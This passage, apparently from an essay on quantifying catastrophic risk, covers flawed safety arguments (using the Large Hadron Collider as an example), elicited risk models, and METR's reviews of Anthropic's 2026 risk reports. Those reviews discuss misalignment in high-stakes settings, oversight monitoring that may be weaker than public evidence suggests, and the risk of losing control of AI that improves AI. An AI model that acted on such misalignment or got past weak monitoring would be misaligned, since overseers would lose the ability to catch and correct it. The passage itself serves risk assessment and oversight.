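Ord and colleagues use the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their test case. Before it opened, some people feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists had published no probability for this, but that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. Suppose his argument had a one-in-a-million chance of being flawed and, if it was flawed, the collider had a one-in-a-million chance of causing the disaster. The total probability would then be 10⁻¹², which is still tiny but is 10²⁸ times his bound.

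One reply is that a flawed safety argument doesn't make a machine dangerous. Most new machines would not destroy the Earth even if nobody had written a safety argument for them, so the risk may be very small even when the argument is flawed. In that case the problem disappears, as the last row of the table shows. The physicists also had more than one argument. Small black holes should evaporate, and if they don't and are dangerous, those produced by cosmic rays should already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. A mistake in data or theory that both arguments use would make that chance higher.

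Another objection is that if tiny probabilities of enormous harm count, people could use them to forbid almost anything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds that this isn't relevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. Those higher probabilities also weaken the first reply in the case of AI, because someone who loses confidence in a safety argument for a very capable system can't simply assume the risk is one in a billion.

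The formula doesn't produce a certified bound, because the chance of a flaw, P(not A), and the risk given a flaw are usually judgments. Those judgments can still show that a claimed bound is too low to believe. If 1% is the lowest upper limit anyone can defend for P(not A), and nobody can limit the risk given a flaw, then a bound on the total risk below about 1% is unsupported.

AI developers' safety arguments have contained errors. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Part of the evidence was a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also found that the argument overlooked the danger from AI that greatly speeds up research without fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's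 evidence alone, but accepted it because later tests and the absence of public reports of such automation supported it.

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers for blocking chemical and biological misuse. Disclosing the gap led Anthropic to revise an earlier risk rating. A bound that assumed working classifiers would have been wrong for those eleven months, however carefully someone had computed it.

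### Thresholds and elicited risk models

Aviation and nuclear regulators state targets as accident rates, whereas frontier AI developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, for example, is twice the rate of progress before AI assistance. That threshold is precise, but it isn't a probability, and measuring the speedup takes judgment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

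The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers to define measurable risk tiers, mainly in terms of capabilities, and to include a safety margin when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Developers may express risk estimates in numbers or words, and the code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe, so they can comply without computing an upper bound on that probability.

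Some researchers attach probabilities to catastrophic or costly events by asking experts. In December 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI published nine risk models of cyberattacks that use AI. Each divides an attack into steps and covers the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage. Human experts and language models playing the part of experts estimated how these quantities change with an AI model's scores on hacking tests. The researchers then combined the estimates by simulation, repeatedly drawing values from the experts' ranges.

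The results are estimates. The true value may lie above even the 95th percentile of such a simulation, because that percentile describes the spread of the experts' opinions. The most pessimistic expert's figure is an upper bound only if at least one expert did not underestimate the true value.

Combining the steps can also introduce errors. Suppose half of the attackers are skilled and pass each of five steps with probability 0.9, while the rest pass each with probability 0.1. The average chance of passing a step is one half, and multiplying the five averages gives 3%. But about 30% of the attackers pass all five steps, because an attacker who passes one is probably skilled and therefore likely to pass the others. The experts should therefore estimate the chance of passing each step given that the attacker has passed all the earlier ones.

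*Big Bang, Low Bar* defends using such rough numbers, arguing that risk managers often have nothing better and must still choose. An elicited model can show which step matters most or how much a safeguard might help, even if its total is wrong by a factor of ten. But an error that large would make the model useless for certifying that a risk is below a limit.

### Risk reports and their reviewers

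Anthropic's August report rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February. Neither term has a probability attached, so nobody can add up the ratings or compare them with a limit. In the report, harm depends on how likely a type of misalignment is, how much damage it could do and whether Anthropic would catch it in time. But the report describes these factors with phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" and "likely to be mitigated", so the overall rating is a judgment rather than the result of a calculation.

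In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this judgment for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. In terms of the formula, they doubted much of the argument but still thought the risk was low if it failed, a belief that becomes harder to defend as models become more capable.

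The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, which led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

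In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works with METR but writes in a personal capacity, says companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She also thinks it is hard to confidently bound the risk of losing control of AI, even over a few months, because AI systems that improve AI might suddenly become much more capable. She wants outside investigators to spend less effort auditing existing claims and more effort producing new evidence, and to publish enough of it for other scientists to reach their own conclusions.
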